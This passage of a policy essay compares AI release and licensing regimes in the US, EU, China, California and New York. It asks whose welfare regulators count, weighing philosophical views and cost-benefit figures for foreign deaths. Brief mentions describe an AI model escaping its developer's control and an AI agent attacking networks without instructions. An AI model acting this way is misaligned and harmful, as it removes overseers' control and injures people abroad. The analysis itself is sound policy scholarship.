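The framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download, including those from China. This is a serious gap for people abroad, because such releases are irreversible. It exposes Americans too, so a narrow concern for the national interest does not explain it. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development and innovation", according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Another reason was practical, since a voluntary scheme depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill, and a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that "China doesn't care about that."

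Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all. Britain's AI Security Institute helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release, at Anthropic's invitation. If the framework rules out such tests, other governments will lose one of their few chances to look for dangers to their own people before a model is released.

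Washington's least binding AI agreement has the broadest language. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that aims at "a positive future for the American people and the world", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The companies promised internal controls to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, wherever those systems are. The accord has no penalties or means of enforcement, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

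### The European Union

The EU's AI Act does not require approval before a general-purpose model goes on sale. Developers of the most capable models must notify the European Commission, test their models, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The Commission can later restrict a model's access to the European market.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and has a significant impact on the Union market. The impact may come from the model's reach or from its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level". The risk of a model causing a disaster in Nigeria, with no significant effect in Europe, would probably fall outside the definition.

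The Act's definition of a serious incident is less restrictive. It includes a person's death or serious harm to their health, and does not specify where either must happen. A developer might therefore have to report a death in Lagos to the Commission, although that death would not by itself make the model a systemic risk.

The Act's territorial scope follows the same logic, depending mainly on where a product is offered or used rather than where it was made. It applies to developers anywhere who offer a model in the EU, and to foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use there. An American company selling a model in France would therefore have these duties, but a French company that offered one only to customers in Africa would not.

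Article 5 of the Act bans certain practices outright, such as social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ban covers selling, supplying and using such systems, but the Act defines selling and supplying as taking place in the Union. A European company may therefore build a banned system and sell it to a customer abroad, provided nobody uses the system or its output in Europe.

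In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to extend the EU's AI Act to EU-based companies that sell or supply banned systems outside the EU, but the extension was dropped in negotiations with the member states. Amnesty International objected that December that European companies could now profit abroad from technology the law treats as an unacceptable threat to human rights at home. In 2020 Amnesty had documented European sales of surveillance technology to Chinese security agencies, including a French company's facial recognition system for the police in Shanghai.

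EU export law fills part of the gap. Under the dual-use regulation of 2021, a government can require a licence to export cyber-surveillance technology that may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The victims live in the importing country, so harm abroad can change the licensing decision. However, the rule covers only tools specially designed for covert surveillance, which excludes many of the systems banned by Article 5 and would normally exclude chatbots and coding models.

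### China

China comes closer to licensing services offered to its own public. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In practice, companies wait for the regulator's approval before launching.

The measures apply to services offered to the public within China's territory, which in practice means the mainland. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A Chinese company that served only users outside China would therefore need no approval under these rules, however much harm its model might do abroad.

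The content rules are national too. Article 4 forbids content that endangers China's national security or incites people to overthrow its political system, and requires services to uphold "core socialist values". Some of its other requirements, such as preventing discrimination and protecting privacy, would benefit foreign users if the developer sold them the same model. But the regulator has no duty to check what happens to those users.

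In 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce met major technology companies to discuss whether and how to restrict exports of their best models, according to Business Standard. Some months earlier, legal scholars had met to work on an economic-security law that might let the government limit frontier systems to domestic release or withhold them from the public entirely. The motive is hard to identify, according to Business Standard, because governments have often cited security to justify trade restrictions that were really meant to protect their industries.

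Either motive would lead officials to count Chinese interests. Export restrictions could still protect some people abroad by keeping the models from some criminals, but would also deprive foreign users of cheap and capable AI.

### California and New York

The broadest definitions of harm come from two American states. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

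The definition does not require the victims to be in California, or even in the United States, so 51 deaths in Jakarta would count the same as 51 in Los Angeles. It is unclear whether the legislators intended this. They may have thought it unnecessary to specify a place, since a disaster on this scale could happen anywhere.

The definition still misses much cross-border harm. Thieves directed the attack on the Mexican government's networks, so it would not qualify as a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight. The thefts that the hypothetical coding model makes possible would not qualify either, whether the victims are American or foreign.

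SB 53 also gives the state no power to refuse a release. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer could disclose that its model poses a catastrophic risk to people in another country and still release it, if its own plan permitted that.

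New York nearly went further in June 2025, when its legislature passed the RAISE Act with a ban on releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. That definition also had no territorial limit, so the victims could be anywhere, though the model needed some link to New York. If the ban had survived, a large enough danger to people in another country could have made a release illegal.

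Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. Its definition of harm still has no geographic limit, but like California's law, the act relies on disclosure.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed an AI licensing law. The closest proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying an advanced system, but it does not make deployment depend on the results.

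One harm the bill names, loss of control over an AI system, is not obviously tied to any one country. Others chiefly endanger the United States, including a foreign adversary's use of a system as a weapon and threats to critical infrastructure, a term that federal law normally reserves for systems vital to the country. The bill also lists damage to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market. An official could count some foreign harm under loss of control, but would have difficulty doing so under most of the other headings.

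In November 2026, the Democrat Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, was rewriting the House bill. The new version would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help to build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It would override only less strict state laws, which could leave California's and New York's definitions in force. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Both bills will lapse and have to be reintroduced unless the current Congress passes them before it ends in January 2027.

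The table compares the rules already adopted. Few require officials to weigh benefits against harms, so the last column shows whose benefits the stated aims or decisions favour.

| Regime | Type of decision | Whose harm counts | Whose benefit counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, June 2026 | Licence for foreigners' access | Americans', as a matter of national security | Americans' |
| US order of 2 June and August framework | Voluntary review before release | Americans', judging by the published order | Americans' |
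| EU AI Act | Duties on developers; Commission can restrict a model later | Mainly people's in the EU | Mainly people's and companies' in the EU |
| China's 2023 measures | Assessment and registration before public launch | The Chinese state's and public's | The Chinese public's and AI industry's |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure, with no approval | Anyone's, if catastrophic | Not weighed |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Disclosure, with no approval | Anyone's, if catastrophic | Not weighed |

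## The case for counting only the nation's own welfare

Most current AI rules favour the country's own people. Some defenders of this approach argue that a government's job is to look after the people it governs, and others argue that refusing a licence would do foreigners little good anyway. They rarely claim that foreigners' lives are worth less.

### Whom an agency works for

A person has "standing" in a cost-benefit analysis if the analyst counts that person's gains and losses. Gayer and Viscusi (2016), in *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Policy Benefits*, argue that standing should normally go to the people of the jurisdiction that bears a policy's cost. They objected to the Obama administration's practice of counting the worldwide benefits of American cuts in carbon emissions. Americans would pay for those cuts, and the policy could not last without their political support.

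Gayer and Viscusi compare cutting emissions that harm other countries with cleaning up pollution that crosses state lines. A state that cleans up a river also helps the states downstream, but its own residents pay, so it will do less than would be best for the country. The federal government can correct this by paying part of the bill. No other country pays the United States to cut emissions, so in their view an American agency has no reason to count the benefits abroad.

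American practice has mostly followed this principle. President Clinton's 1993 order on regulatory analysis says that the American people deserve a regulatory system "that works for them". When the Environmental Protection Agency restricted asbestos products in 1989, it did not count the costs to Canada, which mined asbestos. A Canadian mining company objected, and in 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency did not have to consider effects on people outside the United States.

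The court did not say the agency was forbidden to consider them. Gayer and Viscusi accept that the Clean Air Act does not prohibit a worldwide estimate either. Legal Planet's *Whose Benefits Count?* (2014), a reply to an earlier version of their paper, treats the choice as a policy question that an agency should check against its instructions from Congress. If Congress created an AI licence and told the regulator to count harm abroad, a regulator that did so would be carrying out the wishes of the voters' representatives. The agency's duty to Americans is therefore a reason to leave the decision to Congress, whichever way Congress decides.

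Someone with a duty to serve one group still has some duties to others. A company's directors, for example, work for its shareholders, but they may not poison the neighbours' water to raise the dividend.

A licence also differs from a carbon rule in who bears the cost. Under the carbon rule, Americans pay to reduce damage abroad. If the regulator approves the hypothetical coding model, Americans gain $7 billion and foreigners lose $10 billion. If bearing a policy's cost gives people standing, the foreign victims have standing. Gayer and Viscusi could reply that the relevant cost is the cost of regulating, which Americans would bear if the regulator refused the licence. But that reply works only if the developer is entitled to sell the model until someone stops it, and under a licensing law the developer may not release the model until the regulator agrees.

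Goldsmith (2003) argues in *Liberal Democracy and Cosmopolitan Duty* that liberal democracies have trouble making sacrifices for foreigners, partly because voters do not support them and partly because of constitutional and other obstacles. Goldsmith thinks any account of a democracy's duties must respect these limits, but does not deny that states have moral responsibilities or claim that they never act for others.

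Goldsmith's examples are treaties that would leave the country worse off and military interventions to stop atrocities like the Rwandan genocide. Refusing a licence is much easier, because it needs no treaty or soldiers. Democracies have also passed laws to prevent harm abroad, such as the EU's export rules on surveillance technology. Still, Goldsmith's argument is a good reason to expect regulators to give foreign harm too little weight, because voters will notice the $7 billion and the foreign victims cannot vote.

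### Ignoring foreign harm or reporting it separately

The strict version of the national standard leaves foreign effects out of the analysis, as the EPA did with Canada's asbestos losses. A moderate version estimates them but does not add them to the total. The White House budget office adopted the moderate version in its 2003 guidance, Circular A-4. Gayer and Viscusi report that the office told agencies to focus on citizens and residents of the United States and to report any effects beyond the borders separately.

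*How much will climate change rules benefit Americans?* (Dudley, Fraas and colleagues, 2016), whose signatories included Gayer and Viscusi, also called for agencies to report both domestic and worldwide benefits. It objected to agencies publishing only the worldwide figure, because Americans could not learn from it what they would get for their money.

For the coding model, a strict report would show only the gain at home, while a moderate report would also show the $10 billion loss abroad. An official who followed the national standard would approve the model either way, but with the moderate report a minister would have to defend the foreign loss. The moderate report would also show which foreign harms were largest, so that officials could look for a cheap licensing condition to reduce them. Without the estimate, neither the agency nor a legislature that might want to change the rule could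 do this.

If Americans care about foreigners, Gayer and Viscusi would have the regulator also count what Americans are willing to pay to protect people abroad, but not what those people would pay to protect themselves. Gayer and Viscusi expect the resulting weight on foreigners' welfare to be well below one, because people spend much more on themselves than on charity. At a weight of one-tenth, for example, the coding model would still pass easily.

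But charitable giving may be a poor guide to how much weight regulators should give foreigners' welfare. It shows how much people will pay to help strangers, and they might pay more to avoid harming them. Gayer and Viscusi say that no sound evidence yet exists for choosing the weight.

### What citizens owe one another

Philosophers have defended partiality towards fellow citizens on moral grounds. Miller argues in *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, a reply to the philosopher Nils Holtug, that having a national identity means being committed to a group of people and expecting the same commitment from them. On this view, if two people are drowning and a Swede rescues a fellow Swede first, it is because of this relationship, not because they share a taste in food or furniture.

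One objection is that nobody chooses where to be born. Miller replies that an unchosen fact can still be relevant. Eye colour should not affect most job applications, but it matters if a film script calls for a blue-eyed character. Miller thinks that critics who call nationality "morally arbitrary" have assumed that it is irrelevant, which is the point in dispute.

If Miller is right that citizens owe each other more than they owe foreigners, an American regulator would be justified in working harder to bring a model's benefits to Americans, but not obviously in approving a model that hurts Mexicans. Similarly, parents may spend their money on their own children's education, but they may not steal from the neighbours to pay for it.

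According to a summary of *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, Miller (2005) similarly argues that a state may not violate foreigners' basic rights, even to secure large benefits for its own people. Miller allows a state to favour its own people when it provides resources or protects people from violations by others.

A defender of the national standard can use that last category to argue that the thieves who broke into the Mexican networks violated Mexicans' rights, while a regulator who had approved the model would only have failed to stop them. This reply is better than the general appeal to citizenship. But the regulator would have played a part, because the developer could not lawfully have released the model without its approval, and it might have had a forecast of the thefts when it approved. The reply is also weaker when an AI agent attacks a network without instructions,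 because there is no criminal to blame.

Miller's own work on climate change counts against the reply. In *Global Justice and Climate Change*, Miller (2008) assumes a basic obligation to avoid the serious harm that greenhouse gases do to people in poor countries. Emitters seldom intend harm, and Miller accepts that the harm is indirect, but the lecture still describes failing to prevent it as a violation of human rights and gives states the main responsibility for acting.

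In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), Thomas Nagel bases the special duties of citizens on the power of the state. He argues that because citizens have to obey laws the state makes in their name, they are entitled to ask why those laws treat some of them worse than others. Foreigners do not have to obey the laws in the same way, and the state does not claim to act for them, so it owes them less of an explanation. Nagel's example is immigration policy. It can greatly affect people in other countries, but a government need not give their interests equal weight, provided it respects their basic human rights.

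By the same reasoning, an American regulator would not owe a programmer in Nairobi the same access to a model as a programmer in Ohio. Nagel's view gives much less support to ignoring harm abroad. He holds that some rights, including the right not to be physically attacked, bind everyone regardless of citizenship. He also holds that other countries have a duty to leave a state alone only if that state does not harm others.

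This leaves the regulator free to ignore some foreign losses but not others. If the coding model lowered programmers' wages in Bangalore, it would violate no basic right, so on Nagel's view the regulator could leave the loss out. The regulator would have to count deaths from an epidemic that someone started with a model's help. Stolen tax records fall somewhere in between, and Nagel does not say where the line is.

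Nagel finds it hard to choose between this view and one that gives everyone the same claim to justice, but thinks this view is probably right. He concedes that it is very convenient for people in rich countries, but says that this does not make it false.

### Each government looking after its own people

The national standard also has a practical argument in its favor. Brazilian officials know more than American officials do about Brazilian hospitals, banks and courts, and Brazilians can vote their government out if it fails to protect them. If every government counted its own residents' gains and losses and could act on the result, everyone would be counted.

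Miller recommends a division of labour of this kind for climate change. Countries would first agree on a limit for each nation's emissions, and each government would then decide how to stay within its limit. This respects self-government, and Miller also expects it to improve compliance. But Miller does not let each government set its limit by considering only its own welfare.

The argument works well for harm to a model's users. Suppose a medical chatbot sometimes gives wrong advice but would help patients in Indian districts with few doctors. The Indian government is better placed than an American regulator to decide whether the risk is worth taking. If the American regulator refused the licence to protect Indian patients, it would override a choice that they and their government could make for themselves, and it might hurt the patients.

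It works less well for people who never use the model. Mexico could not have protected its tax records just by banning Claude within its borders, because an attacker can work from another country. How much an affected country can do depends on its resources and the kind of harm.

The licensing regulator also knows some things that the receiving country does not. It may see a model and its test results before release, while the receiving country may first hear of the model when the developer starts selling it. In the United States, the test that decides which models need review is classified. Brazilian officials may know how weak their hospitals' computer systems are without knowing that a new model can break into them.

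If American officials know too little about Brazil, they can ask the Brazilian government for an estimate. Leaving Brazil out amounts to counting the effects there as zero, which is usually less accurate than an informed guess.

### If a rival will release a similar model anyway

Miller mentions a common response to calls for action on climate change, which is that there is no point because China is building so many power stations. Miller thinks such responses are often self-serving but deserve an answer. The equivalent argument about AI is that if an American regulator refuses to license a model, a Chinese developer will release a similar one. Americans would lose the profits, and foreigners would suffer much the same harm.

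The coding model shows how much this depends on timing. Suppose the model would stay in use for 24 months, with its benefits and harms spread evenly over that time. If the regulator refuses, a rival might release an equivalent model after a delay, and foreigners would start losing money again. Foreigners stand to lose $10 billion in all, so refusal spares them, in billions of dollars,

10 × [1 − p(1 − L/24)]

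where p is the chance that a rival releases an equivalent and L is the delay in months. The table shows the result.

| Chance of a rival release | 6 months' delay | 12 months' delay | 18 months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $6.25 billion | $7.50 billion | $8.75 billion |
| 90% | $3.25 billion | $5.50 billion | $7.75 billion |
| 100% | $2.50 billion | $5.00 billion | $7.50 billion |

Even if a rival is certain to follow, refusing the license spares foreigners a quarter of the loss if the rival takes six months and three-quarters if it takes eighteen. A short delay could prevent more of the loss than the table shows if people used the time to repair their networks.

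The cost to Americans depends on what would happen to the developer's profit. Suppose the developer would have kept its customers after the rival arrived, so that refusal costs it the full $6 billion. American users can switch to the rival's model when it appears, so the total cost to Americans is between $6 billion and $7 billion. An official who gave foreign users and victims the same weight as Americans would refuse only if that spared them more than about $6.7 billion. The delay needed is just over 16 months if the rival is certain to follow, and just over 8 months if the chance is 50%.

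(This leaves out the rival's profit. An official who counted that as well would always favour refusal, because the profit would only move from one country to another. Few American officials would count a Chinese company's profit as a reason to refuse an American one.)

If competition from the rival would wipe out the American developer's profit as soon as the rival's model appeared, things would be the same from then on whether or not the regulator had approved the American model. With a rival certain to follow after six months, refusal would cost Americans a quarter of $7 billion, or $1.75 billion, and spare foreigners $2.5 billion. An official who counted everyone would still refuse, although the stakes are smaller. The futility argument therefore depends both on a rival arriving quickly and on refusal costing the American developer profits that it would have kept after the rival arrived.

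Refusal could also backfire if the rival's model were more dangerous, for instance because anyone could download it and remove its safeguards. This would happen only if an American release would have kept the rival's model off the market or stopped attackers from using it, because otherwise attackers would use it either way.

#### How quickly rivals catch up

Events in June 2026 gave the futility argument some support. On 13 June, the day after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the release as a response to the order. Z.ai may have timed the announcement as a response, but it could not have built the model in a day, so GLM-5.2 was probably coming anyway.

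Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of the usage among the top models in 2026. This shows that many customers consider them good enough, or cheap enough, but usage doesn't measure how many months they are behind the best American models.

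The delay also depends on the danger. It was zero for the demonstration that led to the June order, because Kimi K2.7 could already reproduce that demonstration. But a rival might take much longer to match the more advanced abilities of Mythos 5, so a regulator would need a separate estimate for each serious harm.

Some supporters of the futility argument also say that Chinese companies face little regulation. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026), from a Washington think tank, argues that American companies are spending talent and money to comply with foreign rules, while Chinese competitors face "no comparable burden at home". Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that more than 700 models had completed China's filing process by the end of 2025. But that process exempts models offered only abroad, so it would not necessarily stop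 a rival from supplying foreign customers.

American developers used the same argument for years, saying they could not slow down because China would not. In June 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed binding tests before release and giving the government power to block unsafe models.

#### When each side expects the other to go first

The calculation above treats the rival's decision as fixed, but the rival may be watching the American regulator. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a similar problem between two companies, each of which can release its AI system immediately or test it for one period first. The company that releases first wins more of the market. But the system may be unsafe, and if it causes a catastrophe, the company pays for only part of the damage. An early release reveals whether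 the system is safe, and the company can then withdraw it.

Choi and colleagues find that competition can lead both companies to release early even when they would make more money in total by waiting. This is more likely when being first brings a larger advantage and when the two systems are likely to share faults. In some cases each company releases early only because it expects the other to do so.

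If testing is not very informative, a company may instead hold back and let its rival find out whether the technology is safe. The two companies can then make fewer early releases than would be best for them together.

Even a company without competitors may choose the wrong time. In the model, its incentives match society's only if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefits. The coding model's developer would get $6 billion of the $15 billion in benefits, or 40%, so it would have to pay for 40% of the $18 billion in harm, or $7.2 billion. A national regulator's error also disappears if its country's share of the harm equals its share of the benefits.

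Choi and colleagues model companies, but a government cares about its residents' injuries as well as its companies' profits, and it can negotiate openly with a rival government. Two regulators could still face the same problem as the companies. If each approves a dangerous model because it expects the other to do so, each will see the other's approval as proof that refusal would have been futile. A regulator that waited might instead learn from its rival's release whether the technology was safe, but it might learn this only because the release had harmed people.

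## The case for counting everyone's welfare equally

Supporters of the global welfare standard focus on what each person gains or suffers, rather than on the tie between a government and its people that underlies arguments for the national standard. If thieves use an AI model to empty a family's savings account, the loss is as bad for a family in Puebla as for one in Phoenix. On this view, a regulator needs a good reason to count one loss and not the other.

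### Why a border might not matter

The philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known version of this argument in 1972. Someone who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. Singer argues that distance makes no moral difference, so people in rich countries have the same kind of duty to a starving child on another continent.

In *One World* (2002) Singer applies the idea to governments but does not reject all partiality. Parents who favour their own children usually do good overall, because children need particular people to look after them. Singer applies the same test to favouring compatriots and finds much less justification for it. It may be efficient for each state to look after its own residents, but that reason is weak when some states are too poor to do so.

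Simon Caney, a political theorist, argues from consistency in *Justice Beyond Borders* (2005). Most people believe that nobody should have worse prospects because of their race or their parents' class. The usual reasons are that people do not choose these things and that everyone has a life of their own to lead. Those reasons apply equally to nationality, so anyone who accepts them within a country has to explain why they would not also apply between countries.

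Miller replies that an unchosen fact can still be relevant. This bears on who has to help, but it does not show that a death matters less because of where it happens.

Singer, a utilitarian, would add up welfare rather than dollars, and a dollar does more for a poor person's welfare than for a rich person's. Caney gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, and also defends human rights and fair opportunity. If the hypothetical coding model's victims were poorer than the people who gained from it, both would judge it more harshly than its world total of −$3 billion suggests.

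### A say for the people affected

Some democratic theorists reach a similar position by asking who should take part in a decision. A country cannot settle this by a vote, because someone would first have to decide who could vote on it. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, argues for including everyone whose interests the decision might affect. Applied consistently, this principle would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, accepts that in an ideal world there would be no limit on who could vote.

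Fung and Gray, who also start from the principle, point out that people profoundly affected by a decision may have no democratic way to influence it, because democracies are organised by territory. Nobody expects Mexicans to vote on American AI licences, but an American regulator can still count their losses. This is a poor substitute for a vote, though it is better than ignoring those losses.

It is less clear that the principle requires equal weight. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss weighting each person's vote in proportion to how much the decision affects them. Under that rule, a Mexican taxpayer who could lose private records would have more say over a licence than an American with nothing at stake. Summing welfare works similarly, because people who stand to lose more affect the total more. But a vote also gives people some control, whereas under the global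 standard an American official still decides and might misjudge what foreigners want.

### States as trustees

*Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti, 2013) makes a more modest argument from international law. Benvenisti thinks a sovereign state was once like a large estate, separated from its neighbours by rivers or deserts, but is now more like a small flat in a crowded building. He argues that governments therefore hold their power partly in trust for humanity, and should take effects abroad into account even when no treaty requires it.

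This is a duty to consider, and Benvenisti called such obligations "minimal" in the subtitle of a 2011 draft. In a 2013 contribution to Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium*, Benvenisti stresses that foreigners should have a voice, partly because officials who hear from the people affected make better-informed decisions. The theory gives other states no right to intervene, a limit Benvenisti is careful about because colonial powers often claimed to act for humanity.

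An official could meet Benvenisti's duty and still approve the coding model, which the global standard would require the official to refuse. The official might invite comments from foreign governments and estimate the loss abroad, but give that loss only half weight. The duty does rule out the strict national standard, which ignores foreign losses. It also requires more than reporting those losses in a separate column that plays no part in the decision.

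The International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, takes this as support for the theory and its rejection of purely domestic ideas of a state's responsibility. However, the court was writing about fairness between generations, and its advisory opinions do not bind states.

### Benefits abroad count too

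Because the global standard counts foreigners' gains as well as their losses, it would approve the earlier medical model, which a national regulator would refuse. It also gives regulators a reason not to keep a useful model from foreigners. Under this standard, the officials who restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 would have had to weigh the attacks they hoped to prevent against what hospitals and programmers abroad would lose.

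Viscusi and Schoonover (2024), in *Equitable Assignment of Standing for Intergenerational and International Environmental Policies*, draw a parallel with COVID-19 vaccines. The United States gave its own residents priority early in the pandemic and later shared some doses. Viscusi and Schoonover note that this allocation was not the best way to reduce deaths if every country's deaths mattered equally. The case for sharing an AI model is stronger in one respect, because each vaccine dose can go to only one person, while a new user in one country takes little from users in another unless computing capacity is short.

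### What a death abroad is worth

A regulator adding up gains and losses around the world has to compare money with deaths for people with very different incomes. The method of comparison can influence the result more than any of the model's effects.

American agencies use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which measures how much money people will trade for a small change in their risk of death. In Viscusi and Schoonover's example, a worker accepts $900 to face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Ten thousand such workers would together accept $9 million for one expected death, so the VSL is $9 million. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021; page updated March 2026) gives a VSL of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $11.8 million for 2021.

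People with less money pay less to reduce their risks, so the VSL falls with income. For a country *j*, economists often estimate it as

V_j = V_US × (y_j / y_US)^ε

where *y* is income per person and ε is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. If ε is 1, a country with a tenth of American income has a VSL of $1.42 million.

The EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) used an income elasticity of 1 to value deaths from climate change. KUNR (2023) reported that the federal government had never before included deaths abroad in this estimate. But the report did not count all deaths equally. According to figures quoted by the Revolving Door Project, one American death counted as much as about 9 in India or 55 in Somalia.

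Viscusi and Schoonover compare three ways of setting each country's VSL, starting from an American value of $12 million. Using the American value everywhere gives an average of $12 million, and using an income elasticity of 1 everywhere gives $3.17 million. Their preferred method, which uses a different elasticity for each country, gives $3.98 million. It produces a higher average than an elasticity of 1 but lower values for the poorest countries, where they put the elasticity at about 1.5. With that elasticity and the newer American value of $14.2 million, a country with a tenth of American income would have a VSL of about $450,000.

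Supporters of using a local value of a statistical life (VSL) argue that a regulator should respect the preferences of the people affected. If officials asked people in a poor country what a lower risk was worth to them, their answers would reflect their own resources. The American VSL shows only what Americans would pay to protect themselves.

Governments of poor countries have objected before to valuing lives in proportion to income. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, suggested such values, which implied that an American life was worth about 20 Indian lives. After months of argument the panel changed its summary for policymakers, and its 2001 report recommended using the same value in every country.

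#### One licence at three prices

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that runs industrial equipment. It would bring Americans $3 billion in profit and user surplus. Attackers would also use it to sabotage water plants and hospitals, causing an expected 50 deaths in the United States and 1,000 in a country with a tenth of American income. The table leaves out all other effects. For the world average, it scales Viscusi and Schoonover's figure from $3.17 million to $3.75 million to match the newer American figure.

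| $ billion | American deaths | Foreign deaths | Benefits minus deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each death at its local value | 0.71 | 1.42 | +0.87 |
| Every death at the world average | 0.19 | 3.75 | −0.94 |
| Every death at the American value | 0.71 | 14.20 | −11.91 |

The licence passes if the regulator values deaths by local income and fails if it values all deaths equally. The choice of common value does not change the decision here, but it would if the benefits were $5 billion, because the licence would then pass at the world average and fail at the American value. A regulator who used the world average would also value American deaths at about a quarter of the figure other agencies use, which would be hard to defend in Washington.

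Economists often defend local pricing with the Kaldor-Hicks test, which a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. If 10 million people abroad shared the risk in the example equally, each would face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death and, at the local value, would accept $142 to bear it. Compensating all of them would cost $1.42 billion and leave Americans $870 million ahead.

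If the developer actually paid the $142, local pricing would be reasonable. People abroad would be no worse off by their own estimate, and many might prefer the money to having the licence refused. Without the payment, the regulator would be using their poverty as a reason to expose them to risk. Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) note that such compensation is rare.

### Equity weights

An equity weight corrects for the fact that an extra dollar matters more to a poor person. Prest and colleagues explain the version that the White House budget office approved in 2023. A person in group *j* gets the weight

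w_j = (y_j / y_US)^(−η)

where *y* is now the group's median income, and η (the Greek letter eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar counts twice as much for someone with half the income. The budget office suggested 1.4, which makes it count about 2.6 times as much. In a country with a tenth of American income, the weight is 10 if η is 1 and about 25 if η is 1.4.

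Multiplying this weight by the local VSL gives the weighted value of a death. If income differs by the same proportion in both formulas,

w_j × V_j = V_US × (y_j / y_US)^(ε − η)

Deaths in rich and poor countries therefore count alike only when ε equals η. If both are 1, the weight of 10 cancels the lower VSL, and each death in the poorer country counts for $14.2 million. If ε is 1 and η is 1.4, it counts for about $36 million, even though the standard is meant to treat everyone equally. If η stays at 1.4 but ε is 1.5, Viscusi and Schoonover's elasticity for the poorest countries, it counts for about $11 million. A regulator could avoid these differences by using one value for every death and applying equity weights only to money.

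*Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon* (Bressler 2025) shows how much the choice of how to weigh deaths across countries can matter. Bressler's model projects the same deaths in every case, 83% of them in low and lower-middle-income countries. Valuing those deaths by local income puts the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $237, while using the world average for every death puts it at $380. Equity weights give $3,567, and a method that gives extra priority to people who are worse off gives $11,839. By comparison, economists' best-known dispute over how to discount future damage changes the model's result by a factor of only about 4.

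Part of the jump from $380 to $3,567 comes from measuring everything in dollars to an average American. Prest and colleagues compare this to a choice of units. A regulator could use German or Indian incomes as the reference point and reach the same decision, as long as the same weights apply to every cost and benefit.

The German government uses equity weights in its official estimate of carbon damage, and Britain allows them in cost-benefit analysis. American agencies could use them for little more than a year before the Trump administration withdrew the budget office's guidance in 2025. In an executive order that year, the administration also criticized the social cost of carbon for its "logical deficiencies" (Cato Institute, 2025). American agencies now have official values for deaths at home but no agreed value for deaths abroad.

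American practice was inconsistent long before that. In *Valuing Foreign Lives*, Rowell and Wexler (2014) compared how different parts of the government valued foreign lives and found no principle behind the differences. As Rowell later summarised the findings, most domestic regulation valued foreign lives at zero, the military treated wounded enemy fighters as equal to Americans, and disaster aid and court damages fell in between.

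Gayer and Viscusi are among those who suggest that agencies should by default value foreign lives at what Americans are willing to pay to protect them. This measures Americans' generosity, so a foreigner's life would count for less if Americans became less generous. Someone who believes that suffering matters equally everywhere could accept this default as a compromise but not as the right answer.

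### Other people's judgement of risk

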